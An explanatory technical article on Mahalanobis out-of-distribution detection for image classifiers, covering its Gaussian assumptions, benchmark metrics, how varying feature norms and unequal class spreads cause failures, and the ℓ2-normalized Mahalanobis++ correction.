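# Non-Gaussian features and covariance corrections in Mahalanobis out-of-distribution detection

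## The Mahalanobis detector and what it assumes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning model does not resemble the model's training data. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still assign one of those ten labels to an X-ray, a page of text or pure noise, because its output layer has no other options. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier to separate in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble the training data, from OOD inputs, which come from another source or class. The Mahalanobis detector does this by taking the list of numbers that the network computes for an input and measuring its distance from the lists typical of each training class.

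A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is familiar. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and those probabilities can be high even for inputs that belong to no class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They worried about silent failures, such as a diagnostic model giving a confident wrong answer on a case it should have passed to a doctor. What a system does with a flagged input depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention asking a human to step in, steering towards a safe state, or withholding the prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation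 for Conditional Language Models* (2022) applies the Mahalanobis distance to models that turn one text into another, so that a system can generate output for some inputs and withhold it for others.

### From features to a score

An image classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. The final layer only computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class. Those inputs form the feature vector z, the network's last representation of the image. In a mid-sized modern network, z has around a thousand entries.

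Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to summarize the training features with one mean per class and a single covariance matrix. For class k, with Nₖ training inputs, the mean is

μₖ = (1/Nₖ) ∑ᵢ zᵢ, with i running over the inputs of class k.

The covariance matrix records how much the features vary in each direction and how they vary together. To get it, one subtracts from every training feature the mean of its own class, and pools what is left over all N training inputs:

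Σ = (1/N) ∑ₖ ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μₖ)(zᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ.

This shared covariance is the same thing as an average of the separate class covariances, weighted by class size. A new input with features z then has a squared Mahalanobis distance to each class,

Dₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ),

and its score is minus the smallest of these distances:

s(z) = −minₖ Dₖ(z).

A high score means that the input lies close to at least one class, and the detector rejects any input whose score falls below a threshold. This post-hoc method doesn't change the network's weights, so anyone with a trained network and its training data can add it. The 2018 version also combined scores from several layers and altered each input slightly to raise its score before measuring it, but later work mostly uses the last feature vector alone, as do the formulas above. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren,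 Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the class distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, a variance of 4 along the horizontal axis, a variance of 0.25 along the vertical axis, and no correlation between the two. Because Σ is diagonal, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of each squared deviation divided by the variance along its axis. A point 2 units to the right of the mean has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, and a point 2 units above it has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both points are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

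Real features are correlated, so the eigenvectors of Σ do not line up with the coordinates of z. The arithmetic stays the same after a rotation onto those eigenvectors. The detector squares the deviation along each eigenvector, divides by the variance in that direction and adds up the results. When many of a thousand directions have very low variance, a small deviation along one of them can outweigh a large deviation elsewhere.

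If a second class of the same shape and size is centered 6 units to the right, a point halfway between the two means has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25 from each. A point 1.5 units above the original mean has a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9 from that mean. The Mahalanobis score measures closeness to the training data, not confidence in a label, so the detector treats the halfway point as more familiar. A classifier built on the same model would be split evenly between the classes at the halfway point and about 99% sure of the original class at the other point.

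### Where the formula comes from

The distance is what remains of a Gaussian density once the constants are gone. If the features of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance Σ in d dimensions, the logarithm of the density at z is

log pₖ(z) = −½ [ d log 2π + log det Σ + Dₖ(z) ].

The term d log 2π depends only on the number of dimensions. The term log det Σ measures the overall volume of the cloud and is constant because every class has the same Σ. Only Dₖ(z) varies across classes and inputs, so ranking inputs by s(z) gives the same order as ranking them by their log-density under the class that fits them best.

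The volume term cancels only when all classes share the same covariance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* that with a separate covariance for each class, the distance alone is not enough and the volume term has to stay. In the example, the class with variances 4 and 0.25 has determinant 1, whose logarithm is 0. A wider class with variances 16 and 1 has determinant 16, which adds a fixed penalty of log 16, about 2.8, inside the bracket. Without this penalty, stray inputs seem to fit wide classes better than they do.

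If the Gaussian model were exactly right, the threshold could also be derived from theory. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID input from its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so in two dimensions 95% of ID inputs would fall below 5.99. A point at 1 would be well below this threshold, and a member of the class would reach 16 or more only about once in three thousand draws. Evaluations instead set the threshold empirically, at the score that 95% of ID test inputs reach. This fixes the number of ID inputs accepted even if the model is wrong, but a wrong model still changes which ID inputs are accepted and how many OOD inputs are accepted with them.

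### The two assumptions

The derivation uses two assumptions, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, state separately:

- **Assumption I:** the features of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian.
- **Assumption II:** all classes have the same covariance matrix.

The assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance can fail independently. Every class might be exactly Gaussian, but some might be more spread out than others. Or all the classes might have the same covariance but produce extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would.

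Lee and colleagues had a reason to expect both assumptions to hold. If they do, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class given z as a softmax over linear functions of z, because the quadratic part of the distance, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, is the same for every class and cancels. The weights are Σ⁻¹μₖ, and the bias is −½ μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ plus the logarithm of the class's frequency. The last layer of a neural network classifier has the same form, so they reasoned that a network trained with a softmax may well have learned Gaussian features with a shared covariance.

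Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply softmax class probabilities, but the converse does not hold, as Ahuja and colleagues also argue. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of z and rescaling preserves the softmax form, but the resulting class distributions can have almost any shape.

Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax's accuracy on three datasets. This is decent evidence that the means and covariance capture what separates the classes, but much weaker evidence for detection, because zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels when classes are compared, and detection depends on that term. A model can get every comparison between classes right and still be badly wrong about how far an input lies from all of them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance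 Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the shared covariance an implausible assumption, and measurements on several widely used networks contradict both assumptions.

### Misfit and estimation error

A Gaussian detector can go wrong for two quite different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Misfit means that the model is wrong however much data there is. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate it with points scattered along the outline of an ellipse. A single Gaussian fitted to them peaks in the middle, where there are no points, so an input in the empty center would be rated as maximally familiar. More points would only make the estimate of the wrong Gaussian more precise. Pooling the covariance of classes with unequal spreads also causes misfit. Say two equally large classes have vertical variances of 0.1 and 0.4. Pooling gives 0.25 for both, so a vertical deviation of 1 adds 4 to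 the squared Mahalanobis distance in either class. With each class's own variance, it would add 10 in the tight class and 2.5 in the loose one.

Estimation error arises when the covariance is estimated from too few samples, and it can occur even if the model is right. Suppose the true vertical variance is 0.25 but a small sample gives 0.1. A deviation of 2 then adds 40 to the squared distance instead of 16. The formula divides by the variance, so the effect is largest in the directions with the least variance, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated variance in some directions is exactly zero and Σ has no inverse. More data reduces estimation error, and a cruder but more stable estimate also helps up to a point.

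Giving each class its own covariance removes Assumption II and the misfit it causes, but leaves far less data to estimate each matrix. ImageNet-1K, the standard large image collection, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries. A shared matrix is estimated from all 1.2 million images, while a class-specific matrix is estimated from about 1,200. Pooling the classes therefore makes the matrix easier to estimate, but also assumes that the classes have the same covariance. If a detector performs badly with the pooled matrix, the fault could lie in either the assumption or the estimate.

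### How researchers score a detector

Papers on OOD detection often report FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores as less familiar than a randomly chosen ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

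AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it against SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The plain score on the last features, without the extra layers or the input perturbation, had an AUROC of 93.9%, which makes the problem look nearly solved. But its FPR95 was 45.5%, meaning that the detector accepted nearly half of the house numbers as CIFAR-10 images. With both additions the FPR95 fell to 3.6%, but Lee and colleagues had tuned them on a sample of the house numbers, and a deployed system has no such sample of the inputs it must detect.

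Conventions also differ between papers. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, which is 100% minus FPR95. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is instead the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive.

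### The test sets

Most experiments on Mahalanobis detectors use image collections from OpenOOD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues maintain. It separates near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which are plainly different. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groupings.

| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
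|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR sets, the split between near-OOD and far-OOD follows content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets show digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues split its OOD sets by difficulty instead of meaning, and counted as near-OOD those that existing detectors found hard. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

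Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) because the other test sets contain objects from ImageNet classes. They checked 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet out-of-distribution test sets and found that the share showing an object from one of the thousand training classes was 41.6% in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plant images. The benchmarks count it as an error when a detector correctly accepts one of these images, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of roughly 40% on SSB-hard. The mislabeling hurts a good detector more than a poor one, since a good detector recognizes more of these objects. For NINCO, they inspected every image by hand and kept 5,879, in 64 classes. The set is small, but its FPR95 is the least distorted by mislabeled images.

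Müller and Hein ran the plain Mahalanobis detector on NINCO with two ImageNet classifiers. The FPR95 was 58.2% with SwinV2-B, which labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and 31.3% with a Vision Transformer that labels 84.5% correctly.

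## Heavy tails, varying feature norms and unequal class spreads

SwinV2-B is a better ImageNet classifier than the Vision Transformer (ViT), which has 84.5% accuracy, but its Mahalanobis detector accepts nearly twice as many out-of-distribution images from NINCO. The ViT is called augreg after its training recipe, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Both networks are transformers of about the same size, trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Müller and Hein link the gap in detection to the norms of the feature vectors, which are close to what a Gaussian model predicts in the ViT but not in SwinV2-B.

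### How long a Gaussian feature vector should be

A point drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian often lands close to the mean, but in a thousand dimensions this almost never happens. The squared distance from the mean is then a sum of a thousand squared coordinates, whose random variations largely cancel, so nearly all points are about the same distance from the mean. Their norms, which measure distance from the origin, are also about the same.

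To work out the expected norm, rotate the coordinates onto the eigenvectors of Σ, which leaves the norm unchanged. Coordinate i then has variance λᵢ (the i-th eigenvalue) and some mean mᵢ, and in a Gaussian it is independent of the other coordinates. Its square has mean λᵢ + mᵢ² and variance 2λᵢ² + 4mᵢ²λᵢ. Adding up all the coordinates gives

mean of ‖z‖² = tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²,

variance of ‖z‖² = 2 tr(Σ²) + 4 μᵀΣμ,

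where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Müller and Hein combine these with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, to show that the norm should stay near √(tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²).

SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If they were Gaussian with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, their squared norm would have mean 1,024 and variance 2,048, so its standard deviation would be about 45. The norm itself would be about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A norm of 28 or 36 would be more than five standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of a million points would probably contain none that extreme.

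Real covariance matrices spread variance less evenly across directions than the identity does. When most of the variance lies in a few directions, the norm depends mainly on a few terms, so their random fluctuations average out less. If 50 directions shared all the variance equally, the norm would vary by about 10% instead of 2%. The figure of 32 ± 0.7 is therefore only an illustration, and a fair test has to use the means and covariance of the network being tested.

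### Simulated and observed norms

Müller and Hein ran that test on SwinV2-B. For each ImageNet class, they drew simulated features from a Gaussian with the class's own mean and the shared covariance, then compared their norms with those of the real training features. The simulated norms hardly vary within a class, while the real ones have heavy tails and vary far more, both within and between classes. They had estimated the means and covariance from these same training features, so a shift between training and test data can't explain the mismatch.

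The variation between classes bears on Assumption II, that all classes have the same covariance. The average squared norm in class c is ‖μ_c‖² + tr(Σ_c), where Σ_c is the covariance of that class. The simulation uses the correct class means, so if a class's real average differs from its simulated one, its total variance tr(Σ_c) must differ from that of the shared covariance. The variation within classes is evidence against Assumption I, that each class is Gaussian, because a Gaussian class would have fairly uniform norms unless a few directions accounted for most of its variance.

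Besides SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein compared four ViTs with the same architecture but different training. The feature norms also vary strongly in three of these, and their distributions are skewed in different directions. Only the augreg network has norms roughly like those of Gaussian features.

### Quantile-quantile plots

A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot compares a sample with a theoretical distribution rank by rank. To draw one for a network's features, we subtract the class mean from each training feature, project the result onto a chosen direction, and divide by the standard deviation of all the projections. We then sort the values and plot each one against the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution.

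If the sample is Gaussian, the points follow the diagonal. In a standard normal distribution, one value in a thousand exceeds 3.09. If one in a thousand of the projected features exceeds 5, the plot has a point at (3.09, 5), well above the diagonal. Heavy tails on both sides therefore bend the curve upwards at the right end and downwards at the left.

Müller and Hein drew these plots along three directions for SwinV2-B and for DeiT3, a ViT trained with a different recipe, and found much heavier tails than a Gaussian has. The augreg network's plots again came close to the diagonal. Three directions out of a thousand can still be informative, because a projection usually mixes many coordinates, which tends to hide the oddities of any one. A factor that stretches or shrinks the whole vector survives the mixing, so one would expect heavy tails in the projections if the norm varies a lot.

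Müller and Hein take the plots as evidence against Assumption I, but the plots alone can't show that it fails, because they pool all the classes. Unequal class spreads can produce heavy tails in a pooled plot even if every class is Gaussian. Suppose the two classes from the earlier pooling example, with variances 0.1 and 0.4, are both exactly Gaussian. The pooled variance is 0.25, so four standard deviations is 2. Deviations larger than 2 are about 12 times as common in this mixture as in a single Gaussian with the same variance, and nearly all of them come from the class with variance 0.4. The spread of norms within single classes is better evidence that the classes themselves are not Gaussian.

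### Measuring how unequal the classes are

To put a number on Assumption II, Müller and Hein define a variance-deviation score. For each class they form the matrix

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2).

Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) on both sides rescales the feature space so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a unit vector u in the rescaled space, uᵀAu is the relative gap between the class's variance along u and the shared variance. A value of 0.5 means the class's variance is 50% larger than the detector assumes, and −0.5 means it is 50% smaller. The score is the mean of (uᵀAu)² over random directions u, averaged over all classes. A score of zero would mean that every class has the shared covariance.

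There is no need to sample directions. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues aᵢ, the quantity uᵀAu is ∑ᵢ aᵢuᵢ². Squaring this sum produces terms in uᵢ⁴ and in uᵢ²uⱼ². Over the unit sphere these average 3/(d(d+2)) and 1/(d(d+2)), so

mean of (uᵀAu)² = (2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d+2)).

The score is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. The other eight networks Müller and Hein scored fall between 0.12 and 0.23. The score is a mean of squares, so its square root indicates that class variances are typically off by about 50% in SwinV2-B and about 22% in the augreg ViT.

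With a thousand dimensions, the score depends mostly on the overall size of a class's covariance and very little on its shape. If a class has 1.5 times the shared covariance, A is 0.5 times the identity and the class scores 0.25. If its variance is instead 50% above the shared value in half of the directions and 50% below it in the other half, tr(A) is zero and the class scores about 0.0005. Estimating Σ_c from some 1,200 images per class introduces noise, but for Gaussian features this adds only about 0.002 to the score. A value of 0.26 therefore points to real differences between the classes in the overall size of their covariances.

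### How loose classes raise the threshold

The differences in size directly affect the Mahalanobis score. The average squared distance of a class's training features from the class mean is tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_c), which equals d + tr(A). This average is exactly d over all the training data, but it can be much higher or lower for a single class.

Suppose all classes are Gaussian and equally common, half with covariance 0.5Σ and half with 1.5Σ. The variance-deviation score is then 0.25, close to SwinV2-B's. With 1,024 features, members of a tight class have a squared distance of about 512 from their mean, and members of a loose class about 1,536. To accept 95% of ID inputs overall, the detector has to accept all of the tight half and 90% of the loose half, which puts the threshold at about 1,620. It would therefore easily accept an unfamiliar input whose nearest class is a tight one at a squared distance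 of 1,000, even though that is about twice the average for the class's own members and more than 20 standard deviations above it.

In this example, all the false alarms also come from the loose classes. SwinV2-B shows a milder form of the same pattern. Müller and Hein report that, at the usual threshold, the ImageNet test images the detector wrongly rejects come from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If rejections were random across images, about 920 classes would have at least one.

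### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

Varying norms cause another problem, which comes from the formula for the distance itself. Take a feature vector z and multiply it by a factor t, so that it keeps its direction but changes its length. Its squared distance to a class with mean μ is

D(tz) = t² zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2t zᵀΣ⁻¹μ + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

As t shrinks to zero, only the last term remains. The squared distance from the all-zero vector to its nearest class is therefore min_c μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, while for a typical ID input it is about d. If the class means are not very far from the origin, the all-zero vector scores as more familiar than nearly all ID inputs.

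A network can separate its classes well and still accept the origin as ID. Suppose that μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is 100 for every class and that μᵀΣ⁻¹ν is zero for any two different class means μ and ν. Two means are then a squared distance of 200 apart, or about 14 standard deviations, so Gaussian classes would practically never be confused. With 1,024 features, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is a squared distance of about 1,100, and the origin is far inside it at 100. Each class's members lie about 32 standard deviations from their own mean, while the origin lies only 10 from it, so the usual drawing of Gaussian classes as small, tight clusters with plenty of empty space between them is misleading here.

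Next, take an unfamiliar input whose direction is unrelated to any class mean, so that the middle term of the formula is zero, and let zᵀΣ⁻¹z be 1,400. Its squared distance is 1,400 + 100 = 1,500, and the detector rejects it. If the vector were half as long, the squared distance would be 350 + 100 = 450, and the detector would accept it. Shortening the vector by 16% would be enough for the detector to accept it.

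The classes in this example are exactly Gaussian. Short vectors pass because the detector only rejects inputs that are too far from every class. In 1,024 dimensions, a class member would almost never have a squared distance as low as 100, so a second threshold that rejects very small distances would catch the all-zero vector. Such a threshold would be harder to set with real features, because a network whose feature norms vary widely also gives some ID images short features and small distances.

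### The norm-score correlation and the rescaling experiment

Müller and Hein plotted the feature norm of each test image against its Mahalanobis score, using SwinV2-B with ImageNet as the ID data and NINCO as the OOD data. In both datasets, images with larger feature norms had larger Mahalanobis distances. A ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and a ViT pretrained to match images with captions showed the same pattern. The augreg ViT showed no correlation.

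A correlation could be a side effect, since unusual images might have both large feature norms and unusual feature directions. To isolate the norm, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of every NINCO image by a factor α and left the ImageNet features alone. This changed the norm of the OOD features but not their directions or the detector's threshold. At α = 1, the detector accepts 58.2% of NINCO images as in-distribution. The share falls to zero as α rises to 2, and reaches 100% as α falls to about 0.5. The detector still accepts every image at α = 0, where all the features are the zero vector, so in SwinV2-B the origin lies inside the region that the detector accepts.

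The experiment shows that changing the feature norm alone can take the detector from complete failure to complete success on the same images, but it does not establish that small norms caused the detector to miss the NINCO images it missed. Doubling or halving a feature vector might also produce one that the network would never compute for a real photograph.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, note that variation in the feature norm can dominate the covariance fit and increase the overlap between ID and OOD scores. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports that the norm also confounds the density score of normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a probability density without assuming that it is Gaussian. A perfect picture of a cat could therefore count as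 OOD merely because its feature vector has an unusually large norm.

### Blank images and noise

Mahalanobis detectors miss some images that look nothing like photographs. Besides NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images. The sets include plain black, white and grey images and several kinds of noise. Any good detector should reject these, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images in that set.

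On a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, with or without ImageNet-21K pretraining. On the augreg ViT, it accepted none. It failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These failures matter in practice because a broken camera or a covered lens produces such images.

Müller and Hein suggest that an image with little variation produces weak activations throughout the network, and so a short feature vector, which the detector scores as familiar. They measured the norms and found that noise-like images do have fairly short features in most networks. Results from Bitterwolf and colleagues also fit this account. A cosine score, which uses only the angle between a feature vector and the class means, rejected all the black, white and grey images on the same three networks. The directions of these features were unusual enough to detect, but the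 short norms outweighed them in the Mahalanobis distance. Normalizing the features before computing the distance also removes many of the failures.

The problem is much more common on some networks than on others. In Müller and Hein's counts, the unnormalized detector fails 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B and 14 on the caption-trained ViT. It fails all 17 on five other networks and none on four. Three of those four are ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks with lower accuracy than most of the others.

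### Do unfamiliar inputs have shorter features?

Earlier research had treated small feature norms as a sign of an unfamiliar input, which would make the Mahalanobis detector's tendency to accept features with small norms especially damaging. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes lower norms for unseen images as a known pattern, but includes the caveat that unrecognizable images can activate a network strongly.

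*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation. A network's class scores can be written as an input-dependent matrix C multiplied by the activations of a hidden layer. Replacing each entry of C with its sign, +1 or −1, gives a cruder classifier hidden inside the network. If the signs in the correct class's row match the signs of the activations, the hidden classifier's score for that class is the sum of the activations' absolute values. This sum is the ℓ1 norm, a measure of the feature vector's length, so the norm is the hidden classifier's confidence. If that classifier is less confident on OOD inputs, their features must be shorter.

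Park and colleagues checked the theory on a small five-layer network and a ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10. They also varied the training labels. The feature norm separated OOD images from the training images when the labels were real or random, but not when every training image had the same label. The separation therefore seems to come from learning to tell images apart. With random labels, however, the norm did not separate OOD images from new ID images.

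Networks trained without labels can also produce shorter features for out-of-distribution images. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the self-supervised methods SimCLR and SimSiam gave slightly shorter features for CIFAR-10 test images than for the training images, and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images. The same pattern appeared when the two datasets were swapped.

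In publicly available ImageNet networks, however, Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images such as those in NINCO often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, whether or not the network was pretrained on a larger dataset. Noise does tend to have short feature vectors in these networks. They attribute the earlier results to simple networks and very long training.

The theory and the ImageNet measurements are compatible, because the argument only covers OOD inputs on which the hidden classifier has low confidence. The classifier may not have low confidence on a natural image that resembles a training class. For example, networks often mistake the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO for the ImageNet class "sea lion", and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that even the augreg ViT's Mahalanobis detector accepts 98% of them. The CIFAR and ImageNet studies differ in image size, architecture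 and training, among other things, so it is hard to say which difference reverses the pattern.

Müller and Hein attribute SwinV2-B's poor detection to the many OOD images with comparatively short features. But if NINCO features tend to be longer than ImageNet features, short features can't fully explain the poor detection of natural images. The high threshold that loose classes create is probably a large part of the explanation, since it lets OOD images with features of ordinary length pass as in-distribution. The case for short features is much stronger for blank images and noise.

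The reversal also means that a detector can't rely on flagging only short features or only long ones. The first approach would catch blank images but miss many natural OOD images, and the second would do the opposite.

### Why the augreg features behave so well

Unlike SwinV2-B, the augreg ViT has feature norms that vary little, tails that are close to Gaussian, classes with similar spreads, and Mahalanobis scores that do not depend on the norm. The architecture can't be the reason, because other ViTs with the same architecture have none of these properties.

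The best clue comes from a related network, augreg2. It was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K from an augreg checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but with a different learning rate (the size of the training steps) and different augmentations. The table gives Müller and Hein's figures for five networks, all without normalization.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Variance-deviation score | FPR95 on NINCO |
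|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 0.23 | 30.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 0.24 | 52.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 0.26 | 58.2% |

Changing the fine-tuning made augreg2 a slightly better classifier but more than doubled the share of NINCO images that its detector accepts as in-distribution. Its feature norms also vary strongly. ConvNeXtV2-B has a high deviation score but the lowest FPR95 of the five models, so unequal class spreads do not always accompany poor detection.

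An earlier study, *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024), helps to narrow down which training settings matter. It tested 296 ViTs, including 222 from the augreg project that differed in their augmentation, regularization and fine-tuning. Among the base-size networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the learning rate during fine-tuning had a large effect. At a rate of 0.01, the Mahalanobis detector accepted close to 0% of the unit-test images for most checkpoints, while at 0.03 it always accepted at least 30%. A larger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the network's weights more strongly towards zero, also helped. Accuracy did not reveal the problem. Some of the networks that failed the unit tests were among the most accurate, at over 84%, while some with about 79% accuracy passed almost perfectly.

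Müller and Hein hypothesized in 2024 that strong weight decay during pretraining gives the feature space a helpful structure and that a small learning rate preserves it. Their own results suggest that gentle fine-tuning does more than preserve this structure. Before fine-tuning, the pretrained checkpoints accepted 40–90% of the unit-test images, and fine-tuning improved the Mahalanobis detector for every checkpoint. The study compared detection rates and accuracy but not feature norms, so the idea that large training steps harm detection by making the norms uneven rests mainly on comparing augreg with augreg2. These networks differ in augmentations as well as learning rate, and Müller and Hein leave open why the augreg recipe produces such nearly Gaussian features.

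## Removing the feature norm: ℓ2 normalization

The augreg recipe gives a ViT well-behaved features, but most people who use a pretrained network can't retrain it. The training may be too expensive, or the data private. Müller and Hein therefore proposed a correction that works on the features of an already trained network. Their detector, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its ℓ2 norm before fitting the Gaussian model, which keeps only the vector's direction.

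### The Mahalanobis++ procedure

The detector has the same formulas as before and one extra operation:

1. Pass the training images through the network and divide each feature vector by its own norm, ẑᵢ = zᵢ / ‖zᵢ‖.
2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from these normalized vectors.
3. Divide the feature vector of each new image by its norm as well.
4. Score the new image by minus its smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to a class mean.

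The method has no hyperparameters to tune. Step 2 is essential because means and covariances computed from the raw features don't fit the normalized features. A class whose features have norms around 30 may have a raw mean nearly 30 units from the origin, while every normalized feature is exactly 1 unit away. Rescaling the old means to length 1 would not work either, since the average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1.

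After ℓ2 normalization, multiplying a feature vector by any positive number leaves its score unchanged. In the earlier example with 1,024 features, the detector rejected an unfamiliar input but accepted it once its feature vector was 16% shorter. Both versions now get the same score. Rescaling the NINCO features of SwinV2-B, which took the plain detector from complete failure to complete success, would also have no effect.

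### Two classes with norms of 10 and 30

Suppose the features have three coordinates. Class A features have norm 10 and point roughly along the first axis, while class B features have norm 30 and point roughly along the second. Both classes have the same angular spread, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) towards the third axis.

For small angles, the third coordinate is about the norm times the angle. Its standard deviation is 10 × 0.1 = 1 in class A and 30 × 0.1 = 3 in class B, so the variances are 1 and 9. If the classes have the same number of samples, the shared covariance uses the average variance, 5, for both.

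A tilt of 0.3 radians towards the third axis is three standard deviations for either class, so with the correct variance it should add 3² = 9 to the squared distance. If an input with this tilt lies near class A and has norm 10, its third coordinate is 3, which adds only 3²/5 = 1.8. If it lies near class B and has norm 30, its third coordinate is 9, which adds 9²/5 = 16.2. The plain detector is therefore far too lenient around class A, whose features are short, and too strict around class B, whose features are long.

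After normalization, the third coordinate is the angle. Both classes have a variance of 0.01, so the shared variance is also 0.01, and the input adds 0.3²/0.01 = 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in either case.

Norms that vary within a class cause heavy tails in much the same way. Suppose half the members of one class have norm 10 and half have norm 30, with the same wobble as before. The third coordinate then has a variance of 5, but deviations beyond four standard deviations are more than 20 times as common as in a Gaussian, and nearly all of them come from the vectors with norm 30. Normalization removes this excess by giving both halves the same spread.

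The example is tidy because the angular spreads are equal. In general, normalization makes the average squared norm, ‖μ_c‖² + tr(Σ_c), equal to 1 for every class. Hence

tr(Σ_c) = 1 − ‖μ_c‖².

A class whose directions scatter widely has a shorter mean and a larger total variance. If one class has a mean of length 0.9 and another 0.8, their total variances are 0.19 and 0.36. Normalization removes the differences in variance between classes that come from feature length, but not those that come from direction.

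Normalized features can't be exactly Gaussian, because they lie on the surface of a sphere and a Gaussian has some density everywhere. This is less of a problem in a thousand dimensions, where Gaussian features usually have nearly constant norms.

### What changes in the fit

Müller and Hein redrew their quantile-quantile plots with normalized features. For SwinV2-B, DeiT3 and augreg2, the curves moved closer to the diagonal in all three directions, mostly because the long tails shrank. The augreg ViT's curves were already close to the diagonal and hardly changed.

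Normalization also made the class variances more alike. The variance-deviation score fell for ten of the eleven networks and stayed at 0.05 for the augreg ViT. In SwinV2-B it fell from 0.26 to 0.12, which means that class variances were typically off by about 50% before normalization and about 35% after. The classes in SwinV2-B are still far from sharing a covariance.

| Network | Variance-deviation score | FPR95 on NINCO | Mean FPR95, five OOD sets |
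|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% | 41.6% → 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% | 54.2% → 38.2% |
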